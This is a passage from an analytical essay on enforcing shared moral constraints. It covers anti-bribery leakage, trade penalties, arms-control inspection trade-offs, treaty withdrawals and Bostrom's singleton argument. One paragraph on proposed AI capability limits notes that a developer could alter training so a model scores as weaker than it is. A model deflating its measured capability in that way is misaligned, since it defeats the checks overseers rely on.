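After adjusting for industry, size and similar differences, they estimated that bribery by firms from member countries was about 19 percentage points lower than it would have been without the tougher inspections. That is more than the 8-point drop in the table because they assume that these firms would otherwise have bribed more, as the outsiders did. Vietnam had joined the World Trade Organization in 2007, and many observers thought corruption was getting worse for everyone.

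Most of the actual decline was among firms from the few countries that enforced the ban. Firms from countries with weak enforcement mostly bribed about as often as before. Jensen and Malesky suggest that fear of a bad reputation kept these firms from bribing more when bribery generally increased. This would explain why firms from Japan and South Korea, whose governments hardly prosecuted anyone, still compared well with firms from Taiwan and Singapore.

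### Leakage

A less encouraging explanation for the increase among outsiders is that the convention caused it. *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) defines leakage as what happens when a rule reduces a behavior among the actors it covers but increases it among those it doesn't.

When some firms stop paying bribes, bribery can become more profitable for their rivals. Suppose four firms are considering bribing an official for a license worth 100. A bribe and its risks cost each firm 30, and the official keeps the money whether or not the firm wins. If all four bribe, each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth 25 on average, so a sensible firm wouldn't bribe. If the threat of prosecution at home deters two of them, each of the others has a one-in-two chance, worth 50, and bribing becomes profitable.

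Chapman and colleagues built a fuller model on this idea. In their model, a market becomes less profitable as more firms enter. When the risk of punishment keeps out firms from member countries, other firms have more to gain by bribing their way in. Firms from member countries may also hire a local go-between from outside the convention to pay the bribe for them. The survey in Vietnam contained signs of both.

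It is unclear how much of the reduction in bribery by firms from member countries was offset by an increase among outsiders. Firms from member countries made up 59 percent of the foreign investors in Jensen and Malesky's survey. If that share was about the same before and after 2010, the table implies that the proportion of all foreign firms paying bribes fell only from about 26 percent to about 24 percent. The Duke Center for International Development's summary of the later research, *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, describes the increase among outsiders as large enough to offset the reduction entirely.

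The estimate of 19 points is fair if corruption was rising anyway, because the outsiders then show what member firms would have done without the convention. But if the convention pushed the outsiders into bribing, comparing the two groups counts that added bribery as part of the convention's success.

Crippa and colleagues separated them by comparing markets, since leakage should occur only where firms from inside and outside the convention compete for the same business. They collected more than a thousand documented cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019 and measured how much the two groups competed in each market. Where they hardly competed, bribery by firms under the tougher inspections fell by about as much as its earlier average. Where competition was most intense, firms outside the convention added nearly two cases for every case that firms inside it gave up.

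These figures are rough. About a fifth of the firms from member countries in Vietnam still bribed, and documented cases are presumably a small and unusual part of all bribes. The highest levels of competition are also extreme cases. But the pattern is what we would expect from leakage, and a general rise in corruption would not easily explain it.

So the convention has probably helped an honest American firm against German and British rivals, while making some rivals from countries outside it harder to beat. Whether the firm is better off depends on whom it competes with. Where most rivals are outsiders, a partial ban can increase bribery, which is disturbing for people who supported the ban because they thought bribery was wrong.

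Duke's summary recommends bringing in as many of the relevant parties as possible from the start and enforcing the rule more strictly on those who sign. Stricter enforcement is risky without broad membership, because the more effectively members obey, the more there is for outsiders to take.

### When the leading enforcer pauses

On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause enforcement of the American law for 180 days. His order said that the law damaged American businesses and got in the way of foreign policy. In the 1990s, the United States had responded to the old complaint about lost contracts by trying to bind its rivals too, but now it proposed to loosen the constraint on itself.

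The law remained in force, and some cases continued. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration's Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025), a court sentenced one defendant during the pause, and trials in three other cases stayed provisionally on schedule. Prosecutors dropped their case against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant, and lawyers reported that other investigations had stopped. New guidelines ended the review in June. Still, Mondaq's *FCPA Year in Review 2025* describes enforcement in the first three quarters of the year as "almost non-existent".

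Afterwards the department ended some investigations and settlements early but pursued others that it could connect to priorities such as drug cartels or national security. Anderson, in *Making Sense of the Pause, Reset and Emergent Risk in FCPA Enforcement*, calls the result active but less predictable. By the autumn of 2026 American prosecutors were busy with cases against individuals. For October alone, Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) lists guilty pleas by a former aircraft maintenance salesman and a former executive of a printing company, and a judge's refusal to overturn a banker's conviction for a scheme to bribe officials in Ghana. Several of these cases concern events more than ten years old, so they give little evidence of how prosecutors will treat bribes paid today.

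Other countries have not abandoned the ban. In March 2025 Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint taskforce of prosecutors. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that Europe intends to uphold the rules even without the United States. In October 2026 Brazil reached a settlement of about 69 million reais with a Swiss company over payments to Brazilian officials. If Acorn and Allen are right that American prosecutions never did much to make other governments enforce their own laws, a pause in those prosecutions won't necessarily make those governments stop.

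But other governments would have to do much more to replace what the United States did. Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause, staff cuts and the reversal of some sanctions weakened both American enforcement and American leadership. Counts of prosecutions can't show whether firms started paying more bribes, and finding out through a survey like the one in Vietnam would take years. But the pause did show that when one government does most of a coalition's punishing, it can end most of that punishment on its own.

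### Protectionism in moral dress

Critics of trade penalties suspect that the moral arguments for them disguise protectionism, the shielding of domestic producers from foreign competition. A producer who wants protection can always find some rule that his rivals break. The critics can find plenty of support in the history of the bribery convention. Its promoters talked about commerce, and foreign companies paid most of the largest American fines. The guidelines of June 2025 made the commercial purpose explicit by directing prosecutors to consider whether a bribe had deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete.

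One reply is that a selfish motive doesn't make a rule bad. If a German company stops bribing a minister in Nigeria, Nigerians may get a better power station, even if the prosecutor in New York wanted to protect General Electric. A mixed motive can also be useful, because a side constraint alone gives an agent little reason to enforce its rule on others.

The heavy fines don't prove bias either. Foreign companies may have paid more because they bribed on a larger scale, or because their own governments had never given them a reason to be careful.

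This reply is incomplete, because exclusion, like joint punishment, can enforce a bad rule as easily as a good one. Exclusion shows only that those who use it have a market other people need. A rule against bribery needs a separate justification, such as the harm bribery does to people who never agreed to it.

The design of a penalty can help show whether it is meant to enforce a rule or to protect domestic producers. A sincere enforcer applies the rule to its own producers and lifts the penalty as soon as the outsider complies. The Montreal Protocol did well by this standard because members could exempt non-members that showed they were keeping to its limits. Nordhaus's uniform tariff does worse because it would apply equally to clean and dirty factories in countries outside the club. He accepts this to keep the penalty simple and powerful, but existing trade law would probably have to change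 to allow the tariff.

The United States required its shrimp boats to fit their nets with a device that lets sea turtles escape, and in 1989 Congress barred shrimp from countries without similar protection. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its appeal judges accepted that protecting turtles could justify a ban, but they ruled against the way the United States had applied it. The United States had given Caribbean countries more time and help to comply than the complainants, and had insisted on its own method even where another might have worked as well. After it offered help more widely and agreed to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well, Malaysia complained again and lost.

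Poor countries outside a treaty have a stronger objection to trade restrictions than rich ones, because a carbon price or a new fishing net is a heavier burden for them and they often had no say in the rule. Under the ozone treaty, other countries paid for them to switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. This also made the threat of trade restrictions easier to defend, since a country that refuses a rule after others have offered to cover its costs has less to complain about.

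Payment doesn't completely remove the suspicion. A steelmaker protected by a club's tariff loses that protection when the outsider joins, so it has a reason to lobby for terms the outsider can't accept.

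## Detecting violations and surviving withdrawal: arms control

Honest steelmakers who lose some orders to a foreign competitor that cheats on a carbon rule may win them back later, but a state whose rival secretly breaks an arms treaty may lose a war. Such a treaty therefore has to reveal violations while there is still time to respond, and a potential violator has to believe that the response will come.

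Suppose a secret weapons program takes 24 months to produce a decisive advantage, and the other side needs 18 months to rebuild the weapons it gave up. The other side must then discover the program within six months of its start. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, sets itself similar deadlines. It aims to detect within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, go missing, because a well-prepared state could turn the plutonium into bomb parts within weeks.

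Even a detected violation may go unanswered. The strategist Fred Iklé warned of this in his 1961 essay *After Detection—What?*. Similarly, a paper from an American institute skeptical of arms control, NIPP (2026), argues that Washington usually avoids calling out violations in order to protect negotiations, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Governments have a reason to stay quiet, because one that announces a violation must then take burdensome action or be seen to do nothing. When a treaty has many members, each would also prefer that another take on the burden.

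### Inspections that reveal too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. This fear is the usual explanation, but a state can show that it isn't cheating by letting its rival carry out inspections. If the inspections are good enough, neither side has to trust the other, and both save the money they would have spent on weapons.

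Their explanation is that inspectors see too much. Someone who checks a military base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. For a deal to work, inspections must reveal enough that the inspected state wouldn't gain by cheating, but not so much that its rival would gain by using the information to attack or to win an arms race.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that arms in secret pays $k$ in each period and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it hasn't succeeded yet, its rival notices the attempt with probability $\tau$. Let $G$ be what the state gains if it gets the weapons, compared with what it would have if the deal collapsed. Let $S$ be what the deal saves the two sides together, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount for later periods, cheating doesn't pay if

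$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k.$$

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose, since its rival finds out by catching the attempt or seeing the finished weapons. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus what the attempt costs.

With invented numbers, let $\lambda$ be 20 percent, $k$ be 2, $G$ be 40 and $S$ be 10. The right side is then 6 and the left side is $2 + 8\tau$, so the rival needs at least a 50 percent chance of catching an attempt. Satellites and spies give it only 10 percent, and inspections could provide the rest, but they would also reveal where the air defenses are. Suppose that at 10 percent detection an attack is worth 3 less to the rival than keeping the deal, and that each additional 10 percentage points of detection raises the value of attacking by 1. Once detection passes 40 percent, the rival does better by attacking.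 The inspected state therefore can't safely allow the 50 percent the rival needs, and they reach no deal even though both would like one.

A deal becomes possible if the inspected sites hold fewer secrets. If each 10 points of detection made an attack worth only 0.5 more, the inspected state could safely allow a detection chance of up to 70 percent, and any level between 50 and 70 percent would work. A deal also becomes possible if the treaty demands less. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a state whose rival already has a hundred. If the higher limit reduced $G$ from 40 to 30, a 25 percent chance of detection would be enough. Agents with a side constraint usually want the forbidden thing to stop completely, which requires more monitoring.

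The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing useful for war, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspections, each side would learn of any violation at once and could respond as it would have without a treaty, so signing would leave it no worse off. But this assumes that the treaty hasn't slowed the response. A government that has closed its weapons laboratories and dismissed its engineers may know exactly what its rival is doing and still need years to catch up.

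How much inspectors have to see depends on what the treaty bans. Battleships are large, take years to build and are easy to tell from civilian ships, so spies can often count them. Cyber weapons are much harder to count. A ban on producing plutonium requires visits to a few large plants, while a ban on turning existing plutonium into warheads could require searches of many military bases. Inspections reveal less about a country with a free press and privately owned factories, because outsiders already know a lot about it.

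AI developers have a similar problem choosing what to count. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree to limit how capable their systems become, perhaps measured by how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say who would check. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) sees value in the measure but lists drawbacks. One, explained in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, is that a developer could alter its training to make the score look worse without making the model weaker.

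### Iraq and the battleships

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. He had some reason to think so, since American officials admitted in 1999 that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams.

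Outsiders couldn't distinguish a government protecting its leader from one hiding weapons. Iraq had concealed so much in the past that the lack of direct evidence didn't reassure American intelligence agencies. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons. Saddam did plan to restart the programs once sanctions ended, but both countries would have been better off with a deal in which Iraq stayed disarmed and could prove it.

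Between the world wars, France wanted inspections of Germany's army, while Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its own military weaknesses. The great powers agreed only on limits for their largest warships, which they could count without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections when both thought them safe enough, as in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles.

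The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine make up almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much arming was caused by fear of inspectors. Hitler, for example, wanted a large army, and no system of inspections would have changed his mind. Coe and Vaynman's evidence is strongest where both sides seem to have wanted limits and the talks failed over inspectors' access.

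### Chemical weapons and Syria

Three nearly universal treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons differ in what inspectors may see and in what members have given up.

| | Chemical | Biological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 | 1970 |
| Same ban for every member | Yes | Yes | No, five members have the bomb |
| Routine inspections | Yes | No | Yes, in members without the bomb |
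| Notice needed to leave | 90 days | 3 months | 3 months |
| Most serious known failure | Syria's attacks | The Soviet program | North Korea's bomb |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspections of the three. Inspectors watch members destroy their declared stocks and regularly visit chemical plants. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice. To protect secrets, the host may cover up equipment or limit the inspectors to a random selection of rooms, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to show that it is complying. This is a practical attempt to detect more violations without making an attack easier. But no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well it would work against a determined cheat.

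By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. But inspectors can only monitor the destruction of weapons they know about. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. A few months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent from a family that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied it.

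Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But in 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Government forces also dropped chlorine, which is difficult to ban because cities use it to purify water.

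The investigators could therefore establish what had happened, though only after people had died. The response was much less reliable. Russia, Syria's ally, used its UN Security Council veto to end the investigators' mandate. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, and joined Britain and France in further strikes after another attack in 2018. In 2021 the members of the convention suspended Syria's right to vote at their meetings, which was unlikely to worry a government fighting for its survival. Even so, the convention probably saved lives in Syria, because the government would otherwise have had another 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to use.

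### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but no inspectors check whether they comply. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and didn't think it needed biological ones too. Its nuclear weapons meant it would not be helpless if the Soviet Union cheated.

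The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, in one of the largest violations of any arms treaty. Around the time it signed, it was setting up a network of supposedly civilian institutes, called Biopreparat, to develop weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't inspect the site. The convention gave members no reliable way to detect violations, and Western governments learned how large the program was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect, that the program had existed.

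Without inspections, members that complied also couldn't prove it. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret program too. He changed his mind when he toured American sites in 1991 and found none.

Inspections would be difficult even if everyone wanted them. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and a dangerous stock can fit in a freezer. Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and its own biodefense program. In the terms of the example above, it thought that deterring cheating required a higher detection level than it could safely allow. Supporters of the draft replied that even imperfect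 inspections would have made cheating riskier.

No war ever showed whether the Soviet biological weapons program gave the Soviet Union an advantage. The United States could do without biological weapons because its nuclear weapons deterred a biological attack. Agents with no substitute for what they have given up would have much more to fear from a secret violator.

### Nuclear weapons and North Korea's exit

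The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't bind its members equally. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to open their nuclear material to inspectors. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory. Its complaint resembles Kant's objection to binding others to more than they can bind you to in return. The nuclear powers' slow progress on disarmament has strengthened that complaint.

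Still, the treaty has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear states down. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty isn't the only reason, because bombs are expensive and many countries rely on American protection. But a state that has decided not to build a bomb still wants to know whether its neighbors are building one, and inspections help it find out.

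North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see two suspicious sites, North Korea called them military and announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. That agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, saying that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already given the rest in 1993.

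North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other governments had known for more than a decade that something was wrong, and they had almost four years to act after North Korea's second announcement that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test. Better inspections would not have removed two obstacles to acting sooner. The United States had considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, a city of about 10 million people. China, North Korea's main trading partner, feared that severe sanctions would bring down the North Korean government.

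The treaty survived, and no other member has left. South Korea and Japan, the neighbors with the most to fear, had American protection and didn't need to build their own bombs in response. But the fear that inspections help an attacker remains. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping the attackers, which it denied.

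### Russia's neighbors leave two treaties

States gave up chemical and nuclear weapons largely to protect themselves from other states' weapons, but they banned anti-personnel landmines mainly because the mines harm civilians, who may step on them decades after a war. The Ottawa Convention, which 122 countries signed in 1997, forbids members to use, make, store or transfer these mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined. A similar 2008 convention bans cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded.

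Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster-munition convention on 6 March 2025. It argued that Russia had never accepted the ban and was using these weapons in Ukraine, and that Lithuania needed every available means of defense. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined that convention, but they and Lithuania then left the landmine ban.

| Country | Joined the landmine ban | Exit took effect |
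|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

They gave much the same reasons for leaving. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", as JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025) reports. Estonia blamed Russia's war against Ukraine in its formal notice. Finland's government also cited the worsening security situation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* (2026).

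The treaty's exit rules gave the five countries a reason to hurry. A member must give six months' notice, and a member at war can't leave until the war is over. ICDS's *Legality and Reality* (2026), a brief from a defense institute in Estonia, explains that the five wanted to get out while they lawfully could. Ukraine was already at war, so it could no longer leave lawfully. It had used mines heavily since the Russian invasion, and in July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. The wartime rule was supposed to keep members in when they would most want to leave, but it also encouraged members who feared a war to leave beforehand.

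### Does a constraint fail if the main rival isn't bound?

Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* argues that Russia's conduct in Ukraine, together with its absence from the treaty, changed how its neighbors judged the risk of disarming alone. This seems right, but Russia was already outside the treaty when each of the five joined, and they still kept the mine ban for between 13 and 22 years. Russia's absence was therefore not enough to make them leave, and they did so only after they came to see an invasion as more likely.

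Suppose a government values keeping the ban at 1 and expects that lacking mines would add 100 to its losses in an invasion. If it thinks the chance of an invasion is one in a thousand, the expected loss from lacking mines is 0.1 and it keeps the ban. If the chance rises to one in twenty, the expected loss is 5 and it withdraws, although it cares about civilians as much as before. A government that held the ban as a side constraint wouldn't do this calculation. The five governments seem to have valued the ban but judged the expected loss from keeping it too great.

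Persuading Russia to join the ban might not have changed its neighbors' minds either. They most needed Russia to keep the rule against invading other countries, and mines are particularly useful to a small army that has to slow down a large one. If neither side had mines, Russia would still have far more soldiers than Estonia. Hockey players can all accept a helmet rule because it affects both teams about equally, but a ban on mines can leave the weaker side worse off even if everyone obeys it.

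How much mines would help is also disputed. ICDS credits dense Russian minefields with a significant part in stopping Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that some treaty members reject any claim of military usefulness when they compare it with the harm to people. But a weapon can be useful and still be wrong to use. The case for a moral ban is weak if it depends on the weapon being useless, since the ban would then fail wherever the weapon worked.

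### The reply of the states that stayed

The remaining members met in Geneva in December 2025. In their final report, they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this language was too weak. The members also rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty, saying the treaty doesn't allow it. Canada regretted the withdrawals but, according to ICDS, blamed them on Russia's invasion and its threatening behavior toward other neighbors.

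The members' best argument is that governments wrote the ban to restrain armies at war, so a war, or the fear of one, can't be an unforeseen event that excuses them from it. If countries may leave whenever they expect to need mines, the ban protects civilians only where nobody would have laid mines anyway. MAG, a charity that clears mines, acknowledged that the neighbors' fears were legitimate but asked them to keep following the treaty's norms even outside the treaty.

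New Zealand is far from Russia and, like most members, now gives up almost nothing by keeping the ban. These members' compliance is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if an invasion seemed likely. Colombia is stronger evidence, because it has kept the ban even though guerrillas' mines have killed and injured thousands of its people. Norway has a border of about 200 kilometers with Russia and has stayed in both treaties. Its foreign minister said in 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for fighters elsewhere to use them again. A country can therefore keep the constraint while bordering a rival that isn't bound by it, though Norway's border is short, remote and easier to defend than the Baltic states'.

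It is too early to say how much harm the exits will do. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The exits can't explain that figure, because the earliest took effect four days before the year ended, and the Baltic states plan to lay mines only if fighting starts. But Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines again, and in December 2025 the American defense secretary removed limits on where American forces may use them.

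About 160 countries remain in the landmine ban. Brazil and New Zealand didn't give up mines in exchange for Finland's promise to do the same, so Finland's exit gives them no reason to start laying them. For the same reason, they couldn't keep Finland in by threatening to lay mines themselves. By contrast, if one side leaves a missile treaty between two rivals, the other has little reason to go on obeying it.

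## Backing one dominant enforcer

Finland could leave the landmine ban because no other member had the power to keep it in. An enforcer strong enough to stop both violations and withdrawals wouldn't need every competitor's continued consent. Nick Bostrom argues that under some conditions only such an enforcer, in control of the whole world, could protect what people value against competition.

### Bostrom's argument

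In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes "eudaemonic" agents, who spend part of their time and wealth on things they value for their own sake, such as friendship, art and play. Their rivals put everything into becoming richer and more numerous. In one of his scenarios, the most successful workers do nothing but dull, intense work. In another, people who have become computer programs hand over one mental task after another to specialized modules until perhaps nobody conscious is left.

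Agents who spend nothing on what they value grow faster, so in the long run they own almost everything. A government could prevent this within its borders by taxing these agents and subsidizing the others, but that would slow its economy, and it would fall behind governments that cared only about growth. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could escape this problem, because it would have no rivals.

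Suppose that hard workers increase their wealth by 5 percent a year and everyone else by 3 percent. A country where each group owns half the wealth could use taxes and subsidies to make both groups' wealth grow by 4 percent, so each would keep its half. But a country that started equally rich and was made up almost entirely of hard workers would grow by 5 percent a year and be twice as rich as the first after about 72 years. The first country's government might foresee this and drop its policy early, so the way of life the policy protected could disappear long before anyone conquered the country.

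Bostrom's examples concern leisure and consciousness, but the reasoning also applies to a moral constraint that slows growth. He argues that nobody has good reason to be confident that competition won't turn out so badly, though he doesn't claim that it will. If it is heading that way, he argues, only a singleton could prevent it.

### When a local enforcer is enough

Some moral rules make a whole society more productive, contrary to the argument's assumption that protecting something makes it less so. In the earlier example, two honest dealers earn 3 each, while two liars earn 2 each. Although an individual dealer can gain by lying, a fair that enforces honesty should grow faster than a fair full of liars, and it doesn't need to control its rivals to do so.

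A rule that protects outsiders is different. If one fair bans the sale of stolen horses and another sells them cheaply, the first loses customers however well it polices its own dealers. Bostrom's argument applies to constraints like this one, which handicap a whole society and not just some of its members.

### Preventing violators or changing what pays

Bostrom considers two ways to control the outcome. One is to prevent agents with dangerous values from arising. Future minds that reproduce by copying could check every copy against the original, which would practically eliminate random errors. But minds also change as they learn, grow up and acquire new abilities, and preventing all such changes might require a "fossilized" society in which nobody may experiment. Prevention would also come too late. Some people alive today would willingly give up leisure or make many copies of themselves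 to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. He would use prevention only as an aid, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

The other way is to change the incentives. Bostrom thinks banning the competitive practices outright would be wasteful because many of them are useful. Taxing them instead would lead people to continue them only where they brought the greatest return, and the revenue could support eudaemonic agents. He doesn't want to eliminate all other agents, since many are harmless or helpful.

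Bostrom gives several reasons to subsidize people even for doing what they already value. More powerful rivals could rob them or get laws passed against them. Their own values might also change over time. And if a million people each want good lives to exist in the far future, each may leave the spending to the others.

Taxes are better suited to protecting leisure than to enforcing moral constraints. A tax on lying could offset honest horse dealers' disadvantage and keep them in business, but a dealer who paid it could go on selling lame horses to farmers. Ending killing or slavery requires a ban.

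### A moral code as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A world democracy or dictatorship could do this, and so could something other than a government, such as a superintelligent machine. He adds that a moral code could too, if it told its followers to favor one another over everyone else. Once enough agents followed the code and could tell who else did, the rest would gain by adopting it.

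Suppose following the code slows growth by 1 percentage point a year, while favors from other followers would add 4 points if everyone followed it. If followers hold a share $x$ of all resources, they grow $4x - 1$ points faster than outsiders, so the code spreads once they hold more than a quarter. If outsiders can pass as followers half the time, they receive half as many favors as followers do, and the code spreads only once followers hold more than half. As with fines, there is a critical share, and favors can spread a bad code as easily as a good one.

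This possibility makes it harder to distinguish a coalition from a ruler. Dealers who trade only with honest dealers are a coalition, but if every dealer in the world joins and nobody can afford to leave, the result is close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, even though nobody is in charge. In his 2005 paper, Bostrom says the code must prescribe enough to coordinate action across world society, which a rule against lying probably wouldn't do by itself. In his 2004 paper, he requires only that the code provide for its own stability and enforcement.

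He also counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. His conclusion is therefore that only a lasting arrangement without outside rivals can control competition, which is much easier to accept than the claim that the world needs a single government.

The difference between a government and a shared moral code still matters to the people who live under them. A tyrant can take over a government more easily than a habit that billions of people share. But a government can repeal a bad law quickly, while a bad code lasts until many people stop following it together.

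### Coordination and defense

Assadi thinks farming may have spread through the kind of unchosen competition he worries about. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. He says world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers could prevent something similar in the future.

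Coordination is hard to separate from government here too. From 1781 to 1789 the American states belonged to a loose confederation, and Assadi isn't sure whether they were one state or many. He also discusses a proposal that treaty members deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. A deposit of 100 would deter a government that expects to gain 60 by cheating, if others are likely to catch it. But somebody has to hold the money and be willing to keep it when a powerful member cheats.

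Defense is a more distinct alternative. Assadi gives the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a possible example. People there kept hunting and gathering long after farmers had taken over the continents. The farmers had no ships that could reach them. A group that is safe from attack can survive without a singleton even if its neighbors grow faster, but only as long as attackers lack the technology to reach it.

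Bostrom would reply that survival isn't enough, because agents who keep what they have can still end up with a tiny share of the world's wealth if their rivals take everything that nobody owns yet. Whether that matters depends on what the agents want. A pacifist who only wants to avoid killing anyone himself can accept it, but someone who wants as little killing as possible can't, because defending his own country doesn't protect anyone outside it.

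Assadi also uses the three conditions to set a lower limit on the risk. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that no world government forms, a 50 percent chance that strong coordination also fails in that case, and a 70 percent chance that there is no strong defensive advantage if both are missing. Multiplying these gives at least a 21 percent chance that competition, rather than anyone's choice, will determine the future. The numbers are invented, but anyone who puts the risk below 1 percent must be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will be met.

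### A few strong states instead of one

Political scientists have had a similar argument about the world economy. According to hegemonic stability theory, open trade needs one dominant state, or hegemon, that gains enough from open trade to bear the burden of maintaining it and can punish states that don't cooperate. *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plümper, 1996) traces the theory to the economist Charles Kindleberger's work on the Great Depression.

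In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) objected that the theory assumes states can't act collectively, which is probably false. A small group of states can do a hegemon's work. In Snidal's models, a hegemon's decline can lead to a result that is better overall and more fairly shared.

Suppose patrolling a sea costs 12 and is worth 20 to one large state, which therefore does it alone. If that state weakens until the patrols are worth only 9 to it, it will stop patrolling alone. But if two other states also value the patrols at 9, any two of the three can pay 6 each and gain 3 each. Neither will quit, because the other wouldn't pay 12 by itself.

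The difficulty is deciding who gets to be the third state, which contributes nothing and gains 9. Hausken and Plümper find the same conflict in their model of joint leadership. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* adds that great powers need a suitable institution before they can act as a "group hegemon". Still, agents who share a constraint may not need to put one enforcer above the others.

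### Britain against the slave trade

The main precedent for a dominant enforcer of a moral rule is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. From 1791 to 1805, British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and abolitionists expected other countries to follow quickly. The United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil all agreed in principle to stop but did little to enforce their promises. International law also protected their merchant ships from British searches in peacetime.

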